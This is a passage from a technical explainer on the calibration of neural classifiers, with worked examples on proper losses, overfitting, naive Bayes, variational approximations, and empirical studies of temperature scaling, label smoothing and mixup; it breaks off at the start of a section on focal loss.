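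Coverage at one level needs no bins, because every interval has the same stated probability of containing the outcome. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of measured coverage at 90% is about one percentage point. But errors can cancel in the average. If a model's 90% intervals contain every outcome in summer and 80% of outcomes in winter, and the two seasons are equally common in the data, coverage is exactly 90%. A forecaster who gives the same wide range every day can also have perfect coverage, so researchers also need to report the width of the intervals or a proper score such as the NLL of the predicted distribution.

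Coverage directly shows the effect of a variance that is too small, the error that Blei and colleagues warn of in variational inference. If outcomes are normally distributed and a model predicts the correct mean but half the true standard deviation, its 90% intervals contain only about 59% of the outcomes.

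## What theory predicts for discriminative and variational models

Nearly every neural classifier learns by minimising negative log-likelihood. Because this is a proper scoring rule, training should in theory produce calibrated probabilities, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. A generative classifier instead needs a correct model of the inputs in each class. A variational model adds an approximation, and errors in that approximation can raise or lower the model's confidence.

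### Why a proper loss favours the truth

Take one input whose true class probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, and suppose a model reports q₁, …, qₙ instead. Its expected NLL is −Σ pₖ log qₖ. The extra cost compared with reporting the truth is

−Σ pₖ log qₖ + Σ pₖ log pₖ = −Σ pₖ log(qₖ/pₖ) ≥ −Σ pₖ (qₖ/pₖ − 1) = Σ pₖ − Σ qₖ = 0

The inequality holds because log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Predicting any distribution other than the true one therefore gives a higher expected loss. For the Brier score, the increase is Σ (qₖ − pₖ)².

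A model that reaches this minimum at every input reports the true probabilities and is therefore calibrated. No practical network does this, but calibration requires a much weaker condition. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a forecaster of yes-or-no events is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its forecasts, such as replacing every 0.7 with 0.6, lowers the expected loss.

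If the event happens 70% of the time when the forecast is 0.7, then by the inequality above, no other single forecast for those cases gives a lower average NLL. If the event happens only 60% of the time, changing the forecast to 0.6 lowers the average NLL in those cases from 0.696 to 0.673.

Networks cannot carry out arbitrary relabellings, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for smooth ones, in which the adjustment changes no faster than the forecast itself. They call the largest reduction in squared loss that such a relabelling can achieve the post-processing gap, and show that

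smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 · smCE

where smCE is the smooth calibration error described in the previous section. For instance, a gap of 0.0001 guarantees an smCE of at most 0.01. A similar pair of inequalities holds for NLL, with the relabelling applied to the class scores.

Some models fail this condition even with unlimited data. Logistic regression, the simplest discriminative classifier, computes one weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes with a single measurement x, spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the first class and from −1 to 3 in the second. Between −1 and 1 the true probability of each class is 50%, and outside that range the class is certain. The best logistic regression has a slope of about 1.45. It gives the second class a probability of 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is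 50%, and 83% at x = 1.1, where it is 100%. Relabelling the model's probabilities would correct both numbers, but logistic regression cannot do this itself because its output changes smoothly with x and cannot jump from 50% to 100%.

A deep network can approximate such a step with another layer, so if a simple relabelling would noticeably lower the loss, further training or one more layer should find it. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for an idealised procedure that minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity. If the family of models includes every smooth relabelling of its members, and a relabelling adds at most one unit of complexity, then the smCE of the result is at most √λ. Ordinary training of a deep network is only conjectured to resemble this procedure. The theorem also concerns the expected loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training examples.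 The two losses are almost the same when a network is trained on a huge number of examples, each used only once or a few times. They differ greatly when it is trained on a small dataset until it has memorised it. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this explains why older image networks were poorly calibrated and many newer ones are not.

### What happens once the training data are separated

Suppose a two-class network gets every training example right, with the correct class ahead by a score difference of c. On new data, the predicted class is still ahead by c, but it is correct only 90% of the time. The network's confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ), so scaling up all its scores raises c and therefore its confidence.

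| Score difference c | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

The training loss keeps falling as c grows, without reaching a minimum. The test loss is lowest at c = 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy, and rises after that. Accuracy stays at 90% throughout. Guo and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting in image networks. It is easy to correct in this simple case, since dividing the scores by 4.55 takes the last row back to the second.

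*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the usual training method, can make a logistic regression badly calibrated if it runs indefinitely. The paper assumes that the labels follow a logistic model and contain noise, so no classifier can always be right. It also assumes that the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, which means some weighted sum of the inputs separates the examples perfectly. As training continues, the direction of the weight vector settles down but its length grows without limit. In that limit, the test NLL becomes infinite, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant however many examples there are.

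The paper defines calibration error as the average squared difference between the stated and true probability at each input. This is stricter than the usual definition, which a forecaster who always states the base rate would satisfy. The fully trained model also fails the usual definition, because its confidence approaches 100% on almost every input while the noise keeps its accuracy below that.

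The same model is calibrated even in the strict sense if training stops at the right moment, with its predicted probabilities approaching the true ones as the number of examples grows. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the proof shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it. Stopping early has much the same effect as penalising large weights. Wu and colleagues show that, for matching settings, the weight vectors from the two methods differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415.

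### Overconfidence with plenty of data

A model can be overconfident without memorising its training set. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, even when the data follow a logistic model and there are many more examples (n) than weights (d). The overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n when that ratio is small. In their simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 weights, it was visible across the whole reliability diagram.

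For normally distributed inputs, they derive how often the event happens when the model states a probability p. If w is the true weight vector, ŵ the fitted one and θ the angle between them, this frequency is

E[ σ( (‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ · ‖w‖ · Z ) ]

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and Z is a standard normal variable. Confidence is too high if the fitted vector is too long, because the first ratio is then below one. It can also be too high when the length is right and only the direction is off. For example, if both vectors have length 2 and the fitted one points 18 degrees away from the truth, events given a probability of 90% happen about 87% of the time. The model relies partly on features that do not matter, and it cannot tell that they don't.

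The result covers only training without a penalty on large weights, and Bai and colleagues note that such a penalty generally reduces the error. They also construct a replacement for the logistic function, with a matching loss, that makes the fitted model underconfident over part of the range. Classical statistics predicts that when the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, the error at a given confidence is about as likely to be negative as positive. The bias towards overconfidence appears when the number of weights is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, which is arguably closer to modern practice.

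### Far from the training data

A proper loss encourages accurate probabilities only where there are training data. Elsewhere, confidence depends on how the network extrapolates, and a theorem describes this for the most common type, ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the class scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

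*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that an input moving away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters, and never leaves, a region where every class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates in that region, one score pulls ahead of the others in almost every direction, and its softmax probability approaches 100%. For example, if the lead in a two-class network grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 73% at a lead of 1, 99.3% eight units further out and 99.995% ten units beyond that. Temperature scaling divides the growth rate by a constant, so the network still reaches the same confidence, but further out.

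The theorem requires inputs that can move arbitrarily far, so Hein and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to each training example and approach zero as that distance grows. With ten classes, a decay rate of 1 and output weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, their formula gives every class a probability between 9% and 11% at any point more than 2.7 units from the nearest training example.

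A discriminative network is not necessarily confident on every unfamiliar input, but ordinary training does nothing to prevent such confidence. Hein and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards the network for spreading probability evenly across the classes on images of noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the output, and proves that in a ReLU network this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

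### Generative classifiers with the right densities

If a generative classifier's densities p(x|y) and base rates p(y) are correct, Bayes' rule gives the true frequency of each class among inputs like x, so the classifier is calibrated.

Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, call the distinction between generative and discriminative classifiers "superficial" because Bayes' rule links the two. In their view, the two differ only in whether the densities are explicit or implicit. They separate three sources of uncertainty: overlap between the classes, errors in the modelled densities, and the prevalence of each class in the population. Prevalence often changes when the densities don't. If a classifier trained on two equally common classes gives class A a probability of 90%, the input is nine times as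 likely under A as under B. In a population where only 10% of cases belong to A, the correct probability is 50%. Anyone who knows the old and new prevalence can make this correction to any calibrated classifier of either type.

The equivalence has limits. Patrone and Kearsley mainly assume unlimited data, and in practice the two types of model make different errors. Class probabilities also determine only the ratio of the densities. A ratio of 9 may mean that the input is common in class A, or that it is extremely rare in both classes but less rare in A. A generative model can tell these cases apart, at least if its densities are accurate for rare inputs.

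### Counting the same evidence ten times

A wrong density can badly distort a generative classifier's confidence. Naive Bayes, one of the oldest and simplest such classifiers, models each input feature separately and multiplies the results, as if the features were independent within each class. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) lists this assumption among the reasons a classifier's learned probabilities differ from the true ones.

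The error is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and one feature is three times as likely under A as under B. The odds are then 3 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.75. If the input contains ten copies of that feature, the probability should still be 0.75, because the copies add no information. Naive Bayes instead multiplies the odds by three ten times, which gives odds of 59,049 to 1 and a probability of 0.99998.

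Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but partial overlap can also make naive Bayes badly overconfident. Suppose ten normally distributed measurements carry equally strong evidence, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5 within each class. Naive Bayes then overstates the log-odds by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so it gives a probability of 99.6% when the correct one is 73%. Dividing the log-odds by 5.5, as temperature scaling would, corrects every prediction in this symmetrical case. If some groups of features overlap more than others, no single divisor works for all inputs. Naive Bayes can also be underconfident. If two equally strong measurements have a correlation of −0.5 within each class, the correct log-odds are twice what it gives.

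Many deep generative models assume some independence between pixels, though usually not that every pixel is independent. A variational autoencoder, for instance, may treat the pixels as independent once the latent code is known. The code then has to account for all the correlation between them. If the code misses some of it, the model counts the same evidence more than once. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same, so even a small omission could add up over thousands of pixels.

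### Unequal gaps in the variational bound

A variational generative classifier has a further source of error when the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood differs from class to class. The log-odds it computes for class A against class B are

computed log-odds = true log-odds + gap(B) − gap(A)

Suppose the true log-odds of class A over class B are 1, so class A has a probability of 0.73. If the bound is 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) looser for class B than for class A, the computed log-odds are 3 and the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.95. If it is 2 nats looser for class A, the computed log-odds are −1 and the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.27, so it predicts class B, the less likely class.

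A difference of two nats is very small compared with the log-likelihood of an image. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the difference is less than 0.001 nats per value. A model can therefore have an excellent bound by the usual standards and still get the class probabilities badly wrong.

Gaps of this size can easily arise. Each gap is the KL divergence from the approximate distribution of codes to the true one. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) derives this divergence for a normal distribution with correlated components when the approximation treats them as independent. For two components with correlation ρ, it is −½ log(1 − ρ²). Four such pairs, each with a correlation of 0.8, give a gap of 2.04 nats. If the codes have this structure given class B and are uncorrelated given class A, the computed log-odds are wrong by about the amount in the example.

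The error is more harmful when it varies from input to input. If the bound is always 2 nats looser for class B, the classifier behaves as if it had the wrong base rates, and subtracting a constant from the log-odds fixes it. If the bound is instead 2 nats looser for class B on half of the inputs and for class A on the other half, with no predictable pattern, a constant cannot fix it. Inputs with true log-odds of 1 should all get a probability of 0.73, but half get 0.95 and half get 0.27. Temperature scaling can move these probabilities towards 0.5 but cannot correct for the direction of each error. Training on the bound does not favour equal gaps across classes, and only measurements can show how much this affects the scores of diffusion classifiers.

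### A test with known densities

*Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (Lakkapragada, 2026) tests how far calibration depends on choosing the right distribution. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical generative method, fits a normal distribution to each class and assumes that the classes have the same spread. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) lets the spread differ. Lakkapragada's version lets the analyst choose another distribution from the exponential family, which also includes the Poisson, gamma and Weibull distributions. A computer-checked proof shows that the resulting probabilities become calibrated as data accumulate, if the chosen distribution is the true one.

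In the main simulations, each method learned from 1,000 examples with a single measurement each and was tested on 2,000 more, with 100 repetitions. The accuracies of the methods were within 1.5 percentage points of one another on every type of data. Their ECEs were not so close:

| True distribution | Right density | LDA | QDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 1.71% | 4.45% | 1.94% | 4.09% |
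| Gamma | 2.52% | 3.64% | 7.67% | 2.65% |
| Exponential | 2.43% | 5.76% | 12.20% | 2.49% |
| Poisson | 2.07% | 3.12% | 3.43% | 2.23% |

The model with the correct density always had the lowest error, and a model with the wrong density could do much worse. On exponential data, QDA had five times the ECE of the correct model, although QDA makes weaker assumptions than LDA.

The study says that its method reduces ECE by a factor of two to six, but this is not true of the comparison with logistic regression, which nearly ties on three of the four distributions. The formula for the log-odds explains why:

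log-odds = constant + (η₁ − η₀) · T(x)

Here η₀ and η₁ are the fitted parameters of the two classes, and T(x) is a function that depends on the distribution. For gamma, exponential and Poisson data, T(x) is simply x. The log-odds are then a straight line, which is what logistic regression assumes, so the discriminative model is also correct. For the Weibull data T(x) is x³, and logistic regression fits a straight line to a curve. There its excess error persisted up to 10,000 training examples. The study's table tells the same story about the log-odds themselves. With 100,000 Weibull examples, their mean squared error was 0.299 for logistic regression and zero to three decimals for the right density. (The study's text gives a much larger figure for logistic regression.)

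The lowest ECEs in the comparison are close to what a perfectly calibrated classifier would get by chance. If 2,000 predictions from such a classifier with 68% accuracy fill five to ten equal bins, the expected ECE is between 1.9% and 2.6%. On gamma and exponential data, both the model with the right density and logistic regression may be practically calibrated. The experiment supports the view that correct assumptions matter more than whether a model is generative. However, it used simulated data with one measurement and a known family of distributions, while the true density of photographs or sentences is unknown.

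### Do networks need uncertainty in their intermediate layers?

A different argument for variational models comes from neuroscience. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021) asks whether the brain represents uncertainty only about the quantity it has to decide on, or about everything it infers along the way. In the paper's account, ordinary deep networks do only the first. Training on NLL makes the last hidden layer encode class probabilities, but the earlier layers hold no probability distributions. The paper suggests that these networks may be poorly calibrated as a result. As evidence, it cites their badly calibrated probabilities on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. It also cites a suggestion that dropout, which adds randomness to the intermediate layers, might help with such inputs.

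The hypothesis rests on the sound idea that discarding uncertainty partway through a computation can cause overconfidence. Suppose a digit is an 8 with probability 95% if a faint stroke is really there and 5% if it is not, and that the stroke is 60% likely given the image. The correct probability of an 8 is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. A system whose early stage classifies the stroke as present, and passes on only that classification, will assign a probability of 95%.

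An ordinary network doesn't have to discard information about uncertainty. Its layers pass on real numbers, and one of these can represent a probability of 0.6 without the network containing an explicit probability distribution. The true probability p(y|x) is a function of the input, so a deterministic network can compute it in principle. Koblinger and colleagues accept that a system can compute optimal actions directly, without computing probabilities first. They argue that explicit uncertainty has other advantages, such as making it easier to transfer to new tasks and combine several sources of information. Those may be good reasons to represent uncertainty explicitly, but they don't concern calibration on a fixed task.

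Miscalibration does not require intermediate layers either. Logistic regression has none, and Bai and colleagues prove that it is overconfident even when its assumptions hold. Wu and colleagues show that the same model can be calibrated or not, depending only on when training stops. In both results, overconfidence comes from how the model estimates its weights from limited data. The converse of the hypothesis also fails, because a variational generative model has an explicit distribution over its code but can still be badly miscalibrated if its bound is uneven.

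Adversarial examples are also weak evidence for the hypothesis, because calibration concerns how often predictions are right on inputs drawn from the usual distribution, while an attacker selects inputs on which the network is confidently wrong. The hypothesized cause could still contribute to miscalibration in deep networks. Testing this would require adding uncertainty to the intermediate layers without changing how strongly training regularizes the weights, and dropout changes both.

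### Why simple variational posteriors are too narrow

Models with a variational weight posterior address limited data more directly, by averaging predictions over many plausible sets of weights. The exact distribution of plausible weights is infeasible to compute for a large network, so most methods use a mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent and gives each one its own normal distribution.

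Variational inference chooses the approximation q to the exact posterior p that minimises KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p) over weights drawn from q. This average becomes very large if q puts probability where p has almost none, but leaving out regions where p is substantial adds little to it. Suppose two weights can compensate for each other, so that raising one and lowering the other hardly changes the predictions. The plausible pairs then form a long diagonal ridge. A mean-field distribution cannot lie along a diagonal, and if it were as wide as the ridge is long, most of its probability would lie outside the ridge. Minimising KL(q‖p) therefore shrinks the distribution until it fits across the ridge.

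Margossian and Saul prove this for any normally distributed posterior with covariance matrix Σ. The best mean-field approximation has the correct mean, and the variance of weight i is

1 / (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ ≤ Σᵢᵢ

The left side is the weight's variance when all the other weights are known. It can't be larger than the weight's actual variance, and it is smaller whenever the weight is correlated with the others. For two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the approximation keeps 19% of the true variance, or 44% of the standard deviation. If every pair of weights has the same positive correlation ε, the proportion of variance it keeps approaches 1 − ε as the number of weights grows. When Margossian and Saul tried posteriors that were not normal, some individual variances came out too large, but the variances were still too small on average.

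A better search would not remove the problem. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that, when the weights are correlated, no approximation with independent weights can match both the individual variances and the overall spread. Overall spread here means entropy, which for normal distributions depends on the determinant of the covariance matrix. If the two weights above each have a variance of 1, the true posterior has a determinant of 0.19. An approximation with independent weights and the correct variances has a determinant of 1, so it is spread over too many combinations of weights. To match 0.19, at least one variance must be below 1. The usual method gives each weight a variance of 0.19, which makes the determinant 0.036.

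The posterior of a neural network also has many separate peaks. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that when a distribution consists of two well-separated parts, the mean-field approximation tends to put most of its probability near one of them. This loses uncertainty if the peaks give different predictions. Many peaks give the same predictions, because exchanging two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, and ignoring these duplicates loses no predictive uncertainty.

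Peaks that are close together cause a different problem. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) fitted a single normal distribution to two equivalent peaks at varying distances. The distribution settled on one peak only when the distance exceeded a threshold, which was about 5 in that experiment and grew with the width of the peaks. At smaller distances it settled halfway between them, where the weights fit the data worse. A model with those weights underfits, so an overly narrow posterior does not fully explain its errors.

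### Narrow in the weights, but wide in the predictions

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear regression, mean-field models are underconfident on inputs like the training data, not overconfident as one might expect.

Suppose a model predicts a quantity as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ have been nearly equal in all the training data. The data then determine the sum of the weights well and their difference badly. Let each weight have a posterior variance of 1 and let their correlation be −0.9. Mean-field inference gives each weight a variance of 0.19, as before. The variance of the prediction, leaving out noise in the data, is

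| Input | Exact posterior | Mean-field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Unfamiliar: (1, −1) | 3.80 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

Errors in the two weights cancel on familiar inputs, but the approximation doesn't account for this, so its predictions there are too uncertain. On unfamiliar inputs the errors add up, and its predictions are far too certain. The two ratios average exactly 1, and Odgers and colleagues prove that this always holds across the principal directions of the exact posterior. Their main theorem is that, if the prior is the same in all directions, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact one. For test inputs spread evenly in all directions, the mean-field variance is too small on average, as is usually expected.

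The excess can be extreme when there are many weights. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and training inputs that all lie along one direction involving every weight equally. If the data cut the exact variance in that direction to 1% of its original value, the mean-field approximation cuts it only to 91%, even though its mean is correct.

These theorems are about linear regression, and a deep classifier may behave differently. As a rough illustration, if a logistic classifier had the posterior variances in the table and an average log-odds of 2 for both inputs, averaging over the weights would give a confidence of about 87% on the familiar input with either posterior. On the unfamiliar input, it would give about 78% with the exact posterior and 87% with mean-field. With variances of this size, mean-field's extra variance on familiar data hardly matters, but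 its missing variance on unfamiliar data removes most of the reduction in confidence that the method should provide.

Odgers and colleagues use their result to explain the cold posterior effect, the observation that Bayesian networks often predict better when one artificially narrows their posterior. In their setting, narrowing the posterior means multiplying every variance by a temperature T below 1. In the example, T = 0.53 would make the variance exactly right for the familiar input, but the unfamiliar input would need T = 10. Tuning the temperature on ordinary test data therefore makes the model even more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

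## Controlled experiments on convolutional networks

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, which analyse an image by sliding small filters across it, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A ResNet with 110 layers, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers, was more accurate but far too confident. Guo and colleagues trained several series of networks, varying one setting at a time, to find out which design changes affected calibration.

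### Depth, width, normalisation and weight decay

| Setting changed | Network | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers, with 64 filters in each | ResNet | Tended to fall | Rose substantially |
| More filters per layer, with 14 layers | ResNet | Tended to fall | Rose substantially |
| Batch normalisation added | 6-layer convolutional network | Fell slightly | Rose |
| More weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | Fell, then rose | Kept falling well beyond the point of lowest error |

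Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. It worsened calibration at both low and high learning rates (the size of each training step). Weight decay penalises large weights. The best accuracy required much less weight decay than the best calibration, so tuning it for accuracy produced an overconfident network. The top ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones.

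Because the networks in each series differ in only one setting, these experiments are good evidence that the setting affects calibration in that type of network under that training schedule. Guo and colleagues still say that they "cannot claim causality", and their caution is reasonable because changing one setting can alter several things about training. A deeper network, for example, may fit all its training images sooner and then spend more of the schedule raising its confidence. In that case, the extra layers would do little harm to calibration if training stopped earlier.

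Varying one factor at a time also doesn't reveal how factors interact. Depth might be harmless with enough weight decay, but testing that would require networks that combine different depths with different amounts of decay. The experiments also can't show how much each factor contributes to the gap between LeNet and the ResNet, since those two networks differ in many ways, and they don't cover designs invented after 2017.

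### Better accuracy with a worse loss

Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer ResNet through training on CIFAR-100. After 250 epochs (passes through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both the test error and the test NLL dropped at once. The test NLL then rose again, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

The average NLL can rise while accuracy improves if the network grows more confident in its remaining mistakes. Suppose it classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly, with an average loss of 0.20, and gives the true class a probability of 5% on each of the other 29, for a loss of 3.0 each. The average NLL is 1.01. Later it classifies 73 correctly, with an average loss of 0.05, but gives the true class a probability of 0.5% on each of the remaining 27, for a loss of 5.3 each. The average NLL is now 1.47.

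Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* when they repeated the experiment with a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. After the learning rate fell at epoch 150, the whole rise in test NLL came from misclassified images, while the NLL of correctly classified ones kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, as theory predicts once a network classifies all its training examples correctly.

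Stopping training earlier would avoid some of this. When Mukhoti and colleagues used the ECE on held-out data to choose when to stop, calibration improved, but test error was significantly higher.

### How widespread the problem was

Guo and colleagues measured 19 combinations of dataset and network, with 15 bins for the ECE. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10%. These are some of them, before and after temperature scaling:

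| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 22.6% | 6.28% | 1.99% | 0.934 | 0.889 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet, 152 layers | 2.0% | 0.44% | 0.17% | 0.084 | 0.082 |
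| News articles, 20 topics | Deep averaging network | 20.1% | 8.02% | 4.11% | 0.795 | 0.739 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | Tree-structured network | 11.8% | 6.63% | 1.84% | 0.337 | 0.274 |

The last two rows are text classifiers of quite different designs, so the problem was not peculiar to images or to convolution.

The very low ECE on house numbers is less impressive because the network errs on only 2.0% of images. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a network's average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. The same limit applies on CIFAR-10, where old and new networks differed much less. LeNet had an ECE of 3.02%, a 40-layer DenseNet 3.28% and the 110-layer ResNet 4.6%.

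Although the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 was more than three times LeNet's, its probabilities were better overall. Its NLL was lower than LeNet's even before any correction, because it was right much more often, and the gap was large afterwards.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every class score by the same number T before the softmax:

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 6, 3 and 1. The probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 76.6%, 17.1% and 6.3%. The prediction does not change, so the accuracy does not either. A T below 1 would raise the confidence instead.

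One picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. At that value, the average score of the true class equals the average expected if the labels followed the network's own probabilities. When a network is overconfident, the actual average is lower than the expected one, and raising T brings the two into line. When Guo and colleagues refitted T at successive points in training, it rose steadily as the network became more overconfident.

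They also tried more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, but on CIFAR-100 the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, and the ResNet's ECE was 1.32%, compared with 1.26% with temperature scaling. Matrix scaling lets each class's score affect every other class's. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, which they fit on 5,000 images, and the ECE rose to 25.49%. Histogram binning reached an ECE of 2.66% but changed some predictions, which raised the classification error from 27.8% to 34.8%.

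Most of the error was evidently in the overall scale of the scores, since a single number would not have worked so well if networks were overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others, or if their scores had become uninformative. A network that has overfitted in this way still contains nearly all the information required for much better probabilities, and Guo and colleagues call the miscalibration "intrinsically low dimensional". The NLL supports this conclusion, since it fell in all 19 cases. The ECE fell in 18, and the exception was a Reuters news classifier whose ECE was already under 1%.

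Kumar and colleagues showed that ECE can be low after scaling even when errors remain, because the errors cancel within bins. Even so, the result means that a variational model has to outperform an ordinary network with a fitted temperature to justify its extra computation. This is a more demanding standard than outperforming an uncorrected network, which is easy.

Temperature scaling needs held-out data that are correctly labelled and resemble the data the network will be used on. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes the method as practical and widely adopted, but points out that existing calibration methods assume correct labels, which medical images often lack. If a network with many classes is right 90% of the time but one held-out label in five is wrong, its measured accuracy will be only about 72%, and the fitted temperature will lower its confidence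 towards that figure.

### Softer labels

Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of 100%. Label smoothing changes the target to

(1 − α) · yₖ + α/K

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, K is the number of classes and α is typically 0.05 or 0.1. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the rest. The loss on a training image is then lowest when the correct class leads every other by log(91), or about 4.5, and a larger lead makes the loss worse.

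Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, smoothing reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 56-layer ResNet from 15.0% to 2.4%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 2.1% with a temperature of 1.9. On ImageNet, the ECE of another network fell from 7.1% to 3.5% with smoothing and to 2.2% with a temperature of 1.4. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) also reports a lower ECE with smoothing on both CIFAR datasets before temperature scaling.

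The benefit of label smoothing depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 whose ECE was only 2.3% without smoothing. Label smoothing of 0.1 raised the ECE to 8.9%, probably because it made the network underconfident. The smoothed network was trained toward 90% confidence but was right 95.5% of the time.

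Smoothing may also discard information. Müller and colleagues found that it packs the training images of each class into a tight cluster, equally far from all the other classes, so the scores no longer reflect how much a particular picture of a beaver looks like an otter. A handwriting network trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with dropout (0.59% against 0.67%), but a smaller network that learned from the smoothed network's probabilities made more errors than one that learned from the dropout network's (0.91% against 0.74%). In a translation experiment, smoothing reduced the ECE from 5.6% to 1.9%, but the model without smoothing had the better NLL at every temperature they tried.

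A loss of this kind would limit how much temperature scaling can help, and the results of Mukhoti and colleagues fit that explanation. Across their 11 combinations of data and network, smoothing gave a lower ECE than ordinary training in 10, but a higher ECE in all 11 after temperature scaling. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) found a similar weakness in two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. On familiar kinds of text, smoothed models were worse calibrated than ordinary ones, and temperature scaling often made them worse still. Smoothing generally helped on text from other sources.

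### Mixed images

Mixup blends pairs of training images together with their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If λ is 0.7, the input image and its target are both 70% cat and 30% dog. Training draws a new λ each time from a distribution with strength parameter α. When α is close to zero, most images are almost unmixed, and when α is 1, every proportion is equally likely.

Mixup could improve calibration by supplying more varied training images or by softening the labels. To separate these effects, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images as usual but gave each blend the full label of whichever image made up the larger part. Calibration did not improve, so variety alone was not enough. This is stronger evidence about a cause than the comparisons of depth or weight decay, because the control removes the soft labels while keeping the varied images. The result also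 suggests that mixup and label smoothing work partly for the same reason.

The benefit lasted when they extended training to 1,000 epochs. The ordinary network's training loss fell to nearly zero, while the mixup network's loss never fell that far and its ECE did not climb. But strong mixing made networks underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer ResNet had an ECE of 2.3% without mixup, 1.9% with α = 0.4 and 10% with α = 1.

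### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues left the labels alone and changed the loss. Focal loss, which other researchers had introduced for detecting objects in images, is

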